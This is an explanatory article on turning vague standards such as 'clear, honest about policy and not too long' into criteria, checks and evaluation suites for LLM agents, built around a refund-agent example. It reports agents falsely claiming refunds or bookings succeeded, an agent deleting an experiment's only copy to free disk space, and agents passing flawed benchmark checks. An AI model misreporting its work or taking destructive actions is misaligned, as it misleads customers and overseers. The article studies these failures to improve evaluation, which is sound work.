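# Turning vague quality standards into automated checks and evaluation suites for LLM agents

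## What it takes to test an agent's output

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, chooses the actions to take towards a goal. Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the surrounding program can execute, such as a database query or a payment. The model generates a request for a tool, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

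Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses each step as it works. The guide names customer support as a promising use for agents because a support request needs both conversation and action, such as looking up the order, explaining the policy and issuing a refund.

Evaluating an agent means giving it work and deciding whether it did the work well enough. Evaluating earlier language models mostly meant grading one response to one prompt. Agents take many steps and change things as they go, so there is more to grade, and the standard a team starts with is often a phrase in ordinary language. For example, an online shop might tell a support agent that handles refund requests to be "clear, honest about policy and not too long". A manager can read a reply and judge whether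 it meets that standard, but a program can't, because the phrase doesn't define how long is too long or which omissions count as dishonest.

### Why a comparison with one right answer fails

An ordinary software test gives a program a fixed input and compares the result with the correct one. If a shop keeps a 10% restocking fee, the function that computes the refund on a $40 order must return $36. The test works because the programmer knows the correct result in advance and the program returns the same result every time.

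In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether an observed result is correct. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that it is especially acute for agents, whose correctness is "distributional rather than point-valued". A range of answers is acceptable, and the range can depend on who is asking. For example, a customer-service agent could reply well with either "I've refunded $38 to your card, and it should arrive within five days" or "The $38 is on its way back to you; banks usually take up to five days." These replies share few words, so a test that checks for the wording of one will fail the other.

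The route to a good result can vary as much as the wording. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test that the model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written, because it found a loophole in the policy and reached what Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer. (The airline might disagree.)

An agent's output can also vary between runs of the same task. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and searching email, ten times each on six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the model. Final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even where the agent had used the same tools in the same order. The order of tools was much more consistent, averaging 0.87 on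 a scale where 1 means an identical sequence in every run. Where the order was most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Variation in the details that the model passed to each tool had no clear relation to correctness. A test that checked the exact text of the reply would therefore have failed almost every run, including the correct ones.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found that ten runs on identical input produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions on question-answering tasks. Both studies used models well behind the current ones, so the exact figures will have changed. But models still pick their words partly at random, which causes the variation.

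Errors also carry over from step to step. If the refund agent misreads the order number, it can look up the wrong purchase, apply the policy to that purchase correctly and write a fluent reply. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. After that mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the error. A step that followed a wrong step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as a step that followed a correct one. Part of that ratio may come from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to go wrong, but the low rate of recovery also suggests that errors carry over.

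A good final result also doesn't prove that nothing went wrong earlier. Rahman and colleagues examined one run that counted as solved even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent had run out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which contained the experiment.

### One trial of the refund agent

Testing an agent requires its final reply, a record of what it did, and a way to see what it changed. The terms for these are not yet standard, and those used here mostly follow Anthropic's.

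A **task** is one test case, with defined inputs and conditions for success. For the refund agent, the inputs might be a customer's message ("My kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Order 4417. Can I have my money back?"), a policy that allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days, and a copy of the shop's database in which order 4417 cost $38 and arrived twelve days ago. The agent succeeds if a $38 refund for order 4417 exists at the end and the reply meets the shop's standard.

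A **trial** is one attempt by the agent at a task. Teams usually run several trials of each task because runs differ. Each trial uses two programs, both called harnesses. The **evaluation harness** sets up a fresh copy of the database, delivers the customer's message, and later grades the result. The **agent harness** is the program around the model that executes its tool requests. Testing an agent always means testing the model and the agent harness together, so a fault in either can cause a trial to fail.

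Suppose that in the trial, the model requests order 4417 and the agent harness returns the record. The model then requests the refund policy and receives it. Next, it requests a refund of $38, but the payment service times out and the tool returns an error. The model's next output is the final reply: "I'm sorry about the kettle. Your refund has been issued, and you should see $38 on your card within five days."

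The **transcript**, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of the trial, including the messages, the tool calls and their results. The **outcome** is the state of the environment when the trial ends, here the contents of the database. The transcript ends with a refund that does not appear in the database.

A **criterion** is a written statement of one quality that an output must have, precise enough that two competent people would usually reach the same verdict. "A refund of $38 exists for order 4417" is a criterion, while a standard like "clear" must be made more specific to become one. A **check**, which many sources call an assertion or validator, is a rule that applies a criterion to an output and returns pass or fail. A **grader** applies the checks, and can be code, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades the output of another. One task can have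 several graders. In a refund task that Anthropic sketches, one code grader confirms that the database shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket. Another confirms that the transcript shows an identity check and a refund of no more than $100. A judge model grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

An **evaluation suite** is a set of tasks and their graders that the evaluation harness runs together. The shop's suite might include the kettle task, a request made after the 30 days, and a request from a customer with two similar orders.

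### What the reply claims and what the database holds

A check of the reply alone would pass the kettle trial, because the reply is short, polite and clear, even though it is false. This kind of failure is called false success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. In one, the agent reported that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. False success made up 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks, or roughly one in ten of all runs in those two settings. A run counted as a false success if the wording of its closing message indicated success but the end state was wrong, so these figures also include runs in which the agent made the refund it claimed but got something else wrong.

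In the telecom tasks, the share was only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in those tasks could inspect the system's state too, which may have kept the agents' claims closer to the facts, but one setting with 15 cases is too little evidence to establish the cause.

A false claim can also spread beyond the conversation. In one run described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reported an incomplete flight booking as complete and created two real calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed".

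A sound check compares the database with what the task requires. A check that ignored the reply and looked for a success message from the tool would correctly fail the kettle trial. But a success message shows only that the tool did what the model requested, and the request itself can be wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,074 runs of a planning task that the agent declared done. In 393 of them, the environment held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The equivalent for the shop is a refund of $83 instead of $38, with a genuine confirmation from the payment service.

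Checking the outcome can still give the wrong score, because the grader is software and can have faults. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one such fault through 4,320 runs on a customer-service benchmark. The benchmark's scoring function reset the database and applied the reference solution to work out the correct end state, but it never restored the agent's version. Chen's harness read the database again after the session ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. The measured success rate was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5% and a different agent ranked first.

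### The two ways a check can err

A check can pass a bad output, and it can fail a good one. Measuring either error requires a set of outputs that someone has already labelled good or bad. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, a paper on generating checks automatically, define one measure for each error:

- **Coverage** is the number of bad outputs that the check fails, divided by the number of all bad outputs.
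- **False failure rate** is the number of good outputs that the check fails, divided by the number of all good outputs.

Suppose a shop employee labels 100 of the refund agent's outputs, 20 as bad and 80 as good, and a check then grades the same 100.

| | Check fails it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good outputs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

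The check fails 16 of the 20 bad outputs, so its coverage is 0.8. It also fails 8 of the 80 good outputs, so its false failure rate is 0.1. When most outputs are good, even a low false failure rate can make a large share of failures false alarms. Here, 8 of the 24 failed outputs are good, or one in three.

Coverage and the false failure rate need to be read together. A check that fails every output has a coverage of 1, but it is useless because its false failure rate is also 1. When a team requires an output to pass several checks, adding another can raise either figure but never lower it. Two checks that each wrongly fail 8 of the 80 good outputs will together fail between 8 and 16 of them, depending on how many outputs both checks wrongly fail.

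Real checks can do much worse than the one in the table. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested a set of four checks on 100 product descriptions. Two of the researchers had labelled 49 of the descriptions bad. Coverage was 0.73 and the false failure rate was 0.39, so the checks caught about 36 of the bad descriptions and rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. On summaries of medical calls, a set of three checks had a false failure rate of only 0.10 but caught just a third of the bad outputs.

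### Before release and on each new version

A team can run a check on each output before the customer sees it. If the output fails, the system can withhold it, pass the case to a person, or let the agent try again up to a fixed number of times. The team can also run the same check in an evaluation suite whenever it changes the model, prompt, tools or harness, to detect a **regression**, a loss of quality on something the agent used to do well. Any of these changes can cause a regression because an agent's behaviour comes from all of its parts working together, as Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*.

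Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers and product managers, distinguishes guardrails from evaluators. A guardrail delays every reply, so it usually has to finish within milliseconds. If it wrongly fails a good reply, teams treat that as a bug because it affects customers. An evaluator runs after the agent has produced its response and can take longer.

The errors in the table have different consequences in each role. Without a check, the shop sends out 20 bad replies in every 100. With the check in front of the customer, 76 replies go out, of which 4 (about 5%) are bad, and the system holds back 8 good ones. In a suite, nobody is waiting for a reply, and the score needs to change when quality does. The check gives the current version a pass rate of 76%, although 80% of its outputs are good. If a new version produces 30 bad outputs in 100 and the check errs at the same rates,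 it will fail 24 of the bad and 7 of the good. The pass rate will then be 69%, a drop of seven points when quality has fallen by ten.

A failed check can also prevent less in live use than in a suite. In a suite, the refund tool acts on a copy of the database, so a mistaken refund costs nothing. In live use, the money may have left the account before the agent writes its reply, so a check on the reply can block a false statement but cannot reverse the payment.

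## From a vague standard to written criteria

Before a team can write checks for the refund agent, it has to turn "clear, honest about policy and not too long" into a list of criteria. It can look for criteria in the agent's failures or in the agent's prompt. Reading failures takes longer, but it also turns up problems that nobody thought of when writing the prompt.

### Reading failures to find criteria

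Husain and Shankar's guide *AI Evals* recommends a method called error analysis. Someone who knows the customers reads a varied sample of transcripts and writes a plain note on whatever is wrong with each. The reader doesn't try to explain failures yet, and usually notes only the first one in each transcript because later ones often follow from it. Problems that aren't the model's fault count too, such as a missing tracking link when the agent has no tool to fetch one. The reader then groups similar notes into failure types and counts how many fall into each.

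In their guide, Husain and Shankar advise reading at least 30 transcripts by hand before letting a model suggest failures, because early suggestions can bias the reader. After that, a model can search the remaining transcripts for similar cases, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. The reader stops when new transcripts no longer add or change a failure type. Husain and Shankar expect this to take at least 100 transcripts. They present both numbers as opinions about what usually works, not as experimental results.

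Suppose the shop employee who handles refunds does this for the agent. The table shows a few of the notes, the failure types they fall into, and a first-draft criterion for each type.

| Part of the standard | Note on a transcript | Failure type | First draft of a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Doesn't say if she gets her money until paragraph four" | Buried decision | The first two sentences tell the customer whether they will get a refund. |
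| Honest about policy | "Says 60 days, policy says 30" | Wrong rule | Every time limit, fee and condition in the reply matches the written policy. |
| Honest about policy | "Took off the 10% fee, didn't mention it" | Hidden deduction | If the refund is smaller than the price paid, the reply gives the amount deducted and the reason. |
| Not too long | "Pasted in the whole returns page" | Padding | The reply has no more than 120 words. |
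| None | "Says refund issued, but there isn't one" | False success | The reply reports a refund only if the database contains one. |

The last row comes from the kettle trial. The shop's standard doesn't cover it because the false claim was about the refund, not policy, so a team working only from the standard's wording could easily have missed this criterion.

Descript, whose agent edits videos, built its evaluations around three dimensions, which Anthropic lists as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". These would suit the refund agent too. Refunding the wrong order breaks something, failing to issue a refund leaves the request undone, and burying the decision in the reply does the job badly. But "do it well" is as vague as "clear". Descript's product team still had to define criteria for the judge models that now do the grading, and people periodically recalibrate those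 models.

A model can do much of the grouping. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) started from one free-form comment per transcript, which took an annotator less than five minutes to write. A model split each comment into separate points and linked each point to the behaviour it described. Another model grouped similar behaviours into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. When a judge model applied the metrics, its findings matched 60% to 88% of the points the annotators had raised, depending on the kind of agent. (Zhu and colleagues call this share "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a check.) Removing the examples from the metrics lowered the share by up to 30%, which is a good reason to attach a passing and a failing example to every criterion.

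### Would two experts agree?

Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgments. The shop can test its draft criteria by having two employees separately grade the same 20 replies and compare their verdicts.

The two employees agree on which replies meet the word limit, but they disagree on the criterion about the decision when one reply begins "Your order qualifies for a refund." One employee passes it. The other fails it because an order can qualify for a refund that the shop never pays. They rewrite the criterion to require that the first two sentences state whether the shop has issued, will issue or is refusing a refund, and give the amount of any refund. They then agree on the next 20 replies.

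Honesty about policy is harder to write criteria for. Suppose a customer wants to return an unopened coffee grinder after 35 days, and the agent replies, "We accept returns within 30 days, so we can't refund this order." The reply is true, but it omits that the policy also offers store credit for up to 60 days. One employee calls the reply misleading. The other says the customer asked for money and got an honest answer. They could require the reply to mention every alternative in the policy, but then many replies would exceed 120 words, and an agent could still mention store credit in a way that discourages people from asking for it. The shop can write narrow criteria for omissions it has already seen, such as this one. Someone will have to judge the remaining cases individually, because whether a true reply leaves a false impression depends on what the customer already believes, which no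 list of omissions can fully cover.

Two people can also agree on a verdict but disagree on the reasons for it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave one LLM answer the same score for different reasons: it was out of date, incomplete, or off topic. The two employees should write down why they failed a reply and compare their reasons as well as their verdicts.

*AI Evals* recommends having a single expert make the final decisions about quality. This is compatible with a test that needs two people, because the expert can decide what the shop wants and the second reader shows whether the written criterion conveys it.

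### Deriving checks from prompts

When developers see a bad output, they often add an instruction to the prompt. Shankar and colleagues used this habit in SPADE, a method that generates checks from the successive versions of a prompt. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for a note recommending a film. The third version adds that the note should be concise, and the fourth changes this to "concise, not exceeding 100 words". That edit records how the developer turned a vague standard into a specific criterion.

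SPADE compares each version of a prompt with the previous one. A model (GPT-4 in the study) lists the criteria that each change implies, then writes code to check them. Some of these checks ask a language model a yes-or-no question. If a criterion is vague, the model can write several alternative checks. For "concise", it might write one that limits the response to three sentences, one that limits it to 25 words, and one that asks a model whether the response is concise.

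A few prompt versions can produce more than 50 candidate checks, many of them redundant or wrong, so SPADE then filters them using outputs that someone has labelled good or bad. It looks for the smallest set of checks that meets a minimum coverage and a maximum false failure rate, which Shankar and colleagues set at 0.6 and 0.25.

The thresholds have to apply to the whole set of checks because false failures add up. For a system that suggests outfits, SPADE generated 106 candidate checks. Of these, 67 had individual false failure rates of at most 25%, but together they failed 88% of the good outputs. The 40 checks SPADE selected failed only 22% of the good outputs, but coverage fell from 0.97 to 0.62.

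A small sample can also make a useful check look unnecessary, because it may contain no failure for that check to catch. The nine systems in the study had only 34 bad outputs each on average. One version of SPADE therefore also penalizes dropping a check unless the selected checks would already catch everything it catches. GPT-4 judged which checks made others unnecessary, and about 82% of the relationships it identified were correct. Averaged over the nine systems, this version had a false failure rate of 0.10, compared with 0.32 when each check only had to meet the limit individually. Average coverage fell from almost 1 to 0.93. Shankar and colleagues measured these figures on the same outputs they used to select the checks, so results on new outputs would probably be worse.

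Some generated checks did not test whether the response followed the instruction. For "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote code that searched the response for phrases such as "unrelated", but a response can be full of unrelated ideas without containing any of those phrases.

In *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a much larger collection, producing 12,623 criteria for 2,087 prompts that developers had shared through LangChain, a company that makes tools for building LLM applications. They give examples of good and bad criteria for a prompt that asks for at most five highlights from a financial table. "No more than five highlights" is good. "Specific and not overly broad" is bad because it is vague, and correct spelling is bad because it isn't particular to the task. They count a "professional and business-neutral tone" as good because the prompt asks for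 it, though two experts could easily disagree about tone.

Vir and colleagues then trained two small open models, versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to write criteria from a prompt. They scored each model by how closely its criteria matched the reference criteria in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match. Both trained models scored 0.82, while GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.68 in a single attempt. The small models took about 3 to 4 seconds per prompt, compared with 9 for GPT-4o.

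But GPT-4o had written the reference criteria too. It drafted a list, then added what was missing, then removed anything wrong, redundant or hard to verify. People checked the lists for 200 prompts and changed little. The scores therefore show that a small model can learn to reproduce GPT-4o's revised lists cheaply, but not that the criteria catch bad outputs, because the benchmark only compares lists of criteria and never applies them to an output.

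Any method that starts from a prompt also depends on what the developer wrote in it. If the refund agent's prompt contains only the shop's original phrase, a model can suggest a word limit but is unlikely to suggest a criterion about hidden deductions.

### EvalGen: people grade while a model writes the checks

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues added a person to the process. Their tool, EvalGen, has a model read the prompt and propose criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The user also chooses whether code or a judge model applies each criterion. Then, while the model writes several candidate checks for each criterion, the user marks outputs as good or bad.

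EvalGen chooses which outputs the user grades by alternating between likely bad and likely good ones. It treats an output as more likely to be bad if it fails checks that most outputs pass. In a test with 16 grades, choosing outputs at random gave much less predictable results. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate check that best matches the user's grades and reports how well it matches them.

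The measure of the match is called alignment. If C is coverage and F is the false failure rate, then:

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

This is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F, an average that stays low if either number is low. A check that fails every output therefore has an alignment of 0. The check from the earlier table of 100 refund replies, with coverage of 0.8 and a false failure rate of 0.1, has an alignment of about 0.85. (The main text of the paper describes alignment as the harmonic mean of coverage and the false failure rate itself, but the reported scores match the formula above.)

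Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on the product descriptions and medical summaries discussed earlier.

| | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled outputs supplied | 16 | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| Checks selected | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False failure rate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

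On the product task, EvalGen caught 50% more bad outputs than SPADE with fewer than half the checks. One of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen's check for the same problem used a judge model to decide whether the description was entirely positive. On the medical task, EvalGen also used fewer checks, but its results only matched SPADE's.

This is limited evidence that human involvement helps. The study covered only two tasks, and the researchers both labelled the outputs and chose EvalGen's criteria, so they already knew what they considered bad. A false failure rate of 0.39 is also too high for most uses. The researchers started with a limit of 0.10 but had to raise it to 0.40 on the product task before SPADE could find any acceptable set.

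### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to extract up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. They disagreed much more about whether the finished checks aligned with their grades. On a scale of 1 to 7, four rated the alignment 5 or 6, one rated it 4, and four rated it from 1 to 3.

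The main reason for low ratings was that participants were still unsure of their own criteria while grading. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but kept changing those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this **criteria drift** and describe two forms. People added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both accepted an output if most of its entities were proper nouns.

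Another criterion, which banned hashtags, would have failed the two-expert test because two participants read it differently. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the agent shouldn't list Nike at all. The other accepted Nike as long as the # symbol was removed. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades. More grading couldn't have fixed this for the first participant, because every candidate check used the same reading of the criterion.

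One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. A check that matches those labels would reproduce a standard the grader no longer holds.

### Can a standard be fixed in advance?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging some outputs. They doubt that more time would change this, since participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. The study observed nine people in single sessions of about an hour, which is too little to establish that criteria never settle. But it does show that a list written before anyone reads an output is likely to be incomplete.

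The two forms of drift also call for different responses. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing an undisclosed fee has learned something about what customers need. When someone relaxes "all" to "most", they may be correcting a rule that was too strict, or they may just have become used to the fault. The shop can reasonably raise its word limit after finding that good explanations need more room, but it shouldn't start accepting wrong time limits because the agent often gets them wrong.

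Later research supports writing some criteria early. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and maths teaching, along with five language models, to write criteria first from the prompt alone and then after reading outputs. The criteria changed between the two stages, as criteria drift would predict, but the experts often wrote their factual criteria, meant to prevent misconceptions, from the prompt alone. After reading outputs, all three groups wrote criteria about features of those outputs, and their lists became more alike. Only the human participants also responded to errors and gaps in the outputs. Reading outputs can therefore suggest useful criteria but also narrow the writer's attention, and a model that derives criteria from flawed outputs may build those flaws into the standard.

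How people first encounter the criteria may also matter. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 practitioners adjust scores a model had given to records such as essays and CVs. The practitioners discovered their criteria gradually, much as the EvalGen participants had. The researchers then built Attune, a tool that compares records with one another and derives criteria from the differences before the user starts. Eight experts who used it checked the criteria once, added or deleted a few, and rarely returned to them. They spent most of the remaining time adjusting how the criteria combined into a score.

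This suggests that some drift comes from having to invent criteria while seeing the data a little at a time. The experts may also have accepted a plausible list because it was already in front of them. Each expert had only 35 to 40 minutes with a fixed set of records, so the study can't show what would happen when new kinds of record arrived.

In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive as they compared a chatbot's outputs with a judge model's scores. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) also refined their rubrics while using them on essays, but one said judging the rubric and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two". It may help to separate the two jobs by grading a batch under one version of the criteria, noting the doubtful cases, and revising the criteria afterwards.

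### Versions and regrading

A team can number each version of its criteria, store the version number with each verdict, and regrade old outputs when the criteria change. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes one way to revise a rubric without starting again. A model compares experts' written criticisms with the existing rubric, then keeps each criterion as it is or strengthens its wording. It adds a new criterion only when the experts raise a problem that the existing rubric doesn't cover.

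Suppose the shop raises its word limit from 120 to 150, and the failure rate drops from 12% to 5%. The agent may not have changed. Regrading the old replies under the new limit makes the two rates comparable, and a program can do this in seconds because it only has to count words. But if the shop changes what it means by "honest about policy", someone has to reread the old replies, or at least those the change could affect.

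Human regrading also introduces variation. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. The overall scores had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Agreement on the clarity rating was only 0.28, where 0 is what chance would produce. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but this could be due to chance, and the researchers gave each quality about the same weight both times. Despite the title, the results are stronger evidence of inconsistent grading than of standards moving in one direction.

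That inconsistency can make a system look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune a model that selected AI-generated ideas, and the ideas it chose for the second round scored 0.29 points higher. But the unchanged idea's score rose by even more, and after adjusting for that rise, they found no clear improvement. Rating research ideas out of 10 is harder than passing or failing a refund reply, so the shop's employees would probably be more consistent. They can check by mixing some old replies, unmarked, into each new batch. If the verdicts on those replies change while the criteria stay the same, the change comes from the graders, not the agent.

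## Checks written as code

The shop has to choose a grader for each of its criteria. Anthropic advises using code wherever possible because it is fast and cheap, and always returns the same result for the same input. A developer can also see which condition an output failed. But code applies a rule only as written, so it fails good outputs that take a form the developer didn't foresee and passes bad ones that happen to fit the rule.

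### What code can check

| Kind of check | Input | Passes if | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | A reply or tool request | It has the required fields, each of the right type | Passes wrong values in the right format |
| Text matching | A reply | It contains or equals the expected text | Fails a paraphrase, passes a negation |
| Number matching | A number from the reply | It is close enough to the expected value | Sets the tolerance too tight |
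| Length | A reply | It is no longer than the limit | Passes short padding, fails necessary detail |
| Static analysis | Code, without running it | A scanning program finds no listed fault | Misses faults that appear only when the code runs |
| Unit tests | Code, while running it | Each test returns the expected result | Requires details that nobody asked for, or tests too few cases |
| State | The database or files after the trial | They match an accepted end state | Omits a valid end state or misses a side effect |
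| Tool calls | The transcript | Required calls are present and forbidden ones absent | Fails a valid alternative route |

A schema lists the fields that structured data must contain and the type of each. The shop can check that every refund request has an order number and an amount, and can easily send a failure back to the model for another attempt. But the schema won't catch a wrong amount, such as $83 instead of $38. A program that expects one format can also fail correct content in another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt change that made an agent return a list of findings instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list, which could reduce the pass rate to 0%. An evaluation harness should therefore record a crashed grader separately from a failed output.

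Text matching is easy to fool. A check that searches for "issued a refund" will pass "we have never issued a refund for this order". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 widely used benchmarks and provides a checklist of such errors. One example is τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. In 2% of its airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the check searched the reply for text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database.

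A check on a computed statistic needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that still counts as a match, because correct results can differ in their last decimal places. Money stored in whole cents can be compared exactly. The score a check requires should also match the one in the task's instructions. According to Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR found that some of its own tasks asked agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

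Unit tests, which check individual parts of a program, can reject working code. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that agents have to fix, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had this fault. The audit covered 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of all its problems are affected. Tests can also be too weak. In SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, OpenAI found some tests that were too strict and others that incomplete fixes could pass, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken in some way. KernelBench, which grades code for graphics processors, varied the values of its inputs but never their shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

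Zhu and colleagues recommend that checks of the database or files after a trial accept every end state that a successful agent could reach, and cover what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed. They also recommend requiring a change that an agent is unlikely to make by accident. τ-bench didn't do this in 38% of its airline tasks, where the customer asks for something impossible and the agent passes if the database stays as it was. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Such tasks also need a check that the agent told the customer no.

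### Four checks for the refund agent

Suppose the shop also requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before requesting a refund. Here are four of its checks in pseudocode, where `before` and `after` are copies of the database from the start and end of the trial.

```
word_limit(reply):
    PASS if number_of_words(reply) <= 120
    otherwise FAIL

correct_refund(before, after, task):
    new = refunds in after that are not in before
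    PASS if new contains exactly one refund
        and it is for task.order
        and its amount in cents equals task.amount
        and no other order or customer record changed
    otherwise FAIL

true_amounts(reply, after, task):
    claimed = all dollar amounts in the reply
    paid    = amounts of all refunds for task.order in after
    PASS if every amount in claimed is also in paid
    otherwise FAIL

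identity_first(transcript):
    for each request to issue a refund:
        FAIL unless an earlier identity check
            succeeded for the same customer
    PASS
```

In the kettle trial, the agent's refund request timed out, but its reply promised the customer $38. The reply passes `word_limit`. The trial fails `correct_refund` because there is no refund, and `true_amounts` because the $38 matches nothing in the database. It also fails `identity_first` because the agent never verified the customer's identity. If `identity_first` had examined only completed payments, it would have missed this mistake because the refund request timed out.

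`true_amounts` is the weakest of the four. It fails "You paid $40, and after the $4 restocking fee your refund is $36", which is the explanation the shop wants. It also passes "Your refund has been issued" when there is no refund, because the reply contains no amount to compare. The shop could have the agent return the refund's status and amount in separate fields, which code can easily compare with the database. But the written reply could still contradict those fields, so a judge model or a person would have to read it.

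`correct_refund` requires the right amount in advance. The shop can supply that for a test case but not for a new request from a customer, so this check belongs in the evaluation suite. The other three checks can also run on live replies.

### A word limit in place of "not too long"

A word limit is a proxy for what the shop asked for. How long a reply should be depends on how much the customer needs to know, which a program can't count. The limit is useful only because padded replies tend to have more words than good ones.

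The word-limit check can err in both directions. If a customer asks "Has my refund gone through?", a 100-word answer passes although one sentence would do. A customer returning three items under three different rules may need a 160-word reply, which fails. An agent can also get under the limit by leaving out the reason for a deduction, which breaks another criterion.

Short replies don't necessarily serve customers better, either. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) compared three models on τ-bench. GPT-5 wrote about twice as much per message as Kimi K2 Thinking, but the simulated customers sent a similar number of messages to each. A judge model rated GPT-5 as respecting the customer's stated wishes in 97% to 98% of runs, compared with 91% for Kimi. Mistral Large 3, whose messages were of intermediate length, did worst, at 74% in the airline tasks and 85% in the retail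 tasks. A team that chose the model with the shortest replies would have missed the one that best followed customers' wishes. But three models are too few to show that longer replies are better, especially since GPT-5 also completed the most tasks.

The shop can make the limit less crude by allowing, for example, 80 words plus 40 for each item the customer asks about. It can also set the limit so high that almost every reply above it is bad, and have a judge model or a person check shorter replies for padding.

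### Grading the outcome or the path

A check on tool calls grades the steps the agent took. The simplest version requires a fixed sequence, such as looking up the order, reading the policy, verifying the customer and issuing the refund. An agent that reads the policy first would fail, even though the customer gets the same refund. Anthropic has found such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid sequences the developers didn't anticipate, so it recommends grading what the agent produced.

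Outcome checks can be too rigid as well, if they leave out an acceptable result. If the shop's policy lets a customer choose a replacement kettle, `correct_refund` will fail an agent that correctly arranges one. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) avoids this by defining a group of alternative end states for each required outcome and accepting any one of them. Its 47 simulations are based on real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care.

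Checking only the outcome isn't enough when a rule protects someone during the work but leaves no trace in the result. For example, if an agent refunds the right customer without verifying their identity, the refund looks the same as one made after verification, but an agent that skips this step might send the next refund to a thief.

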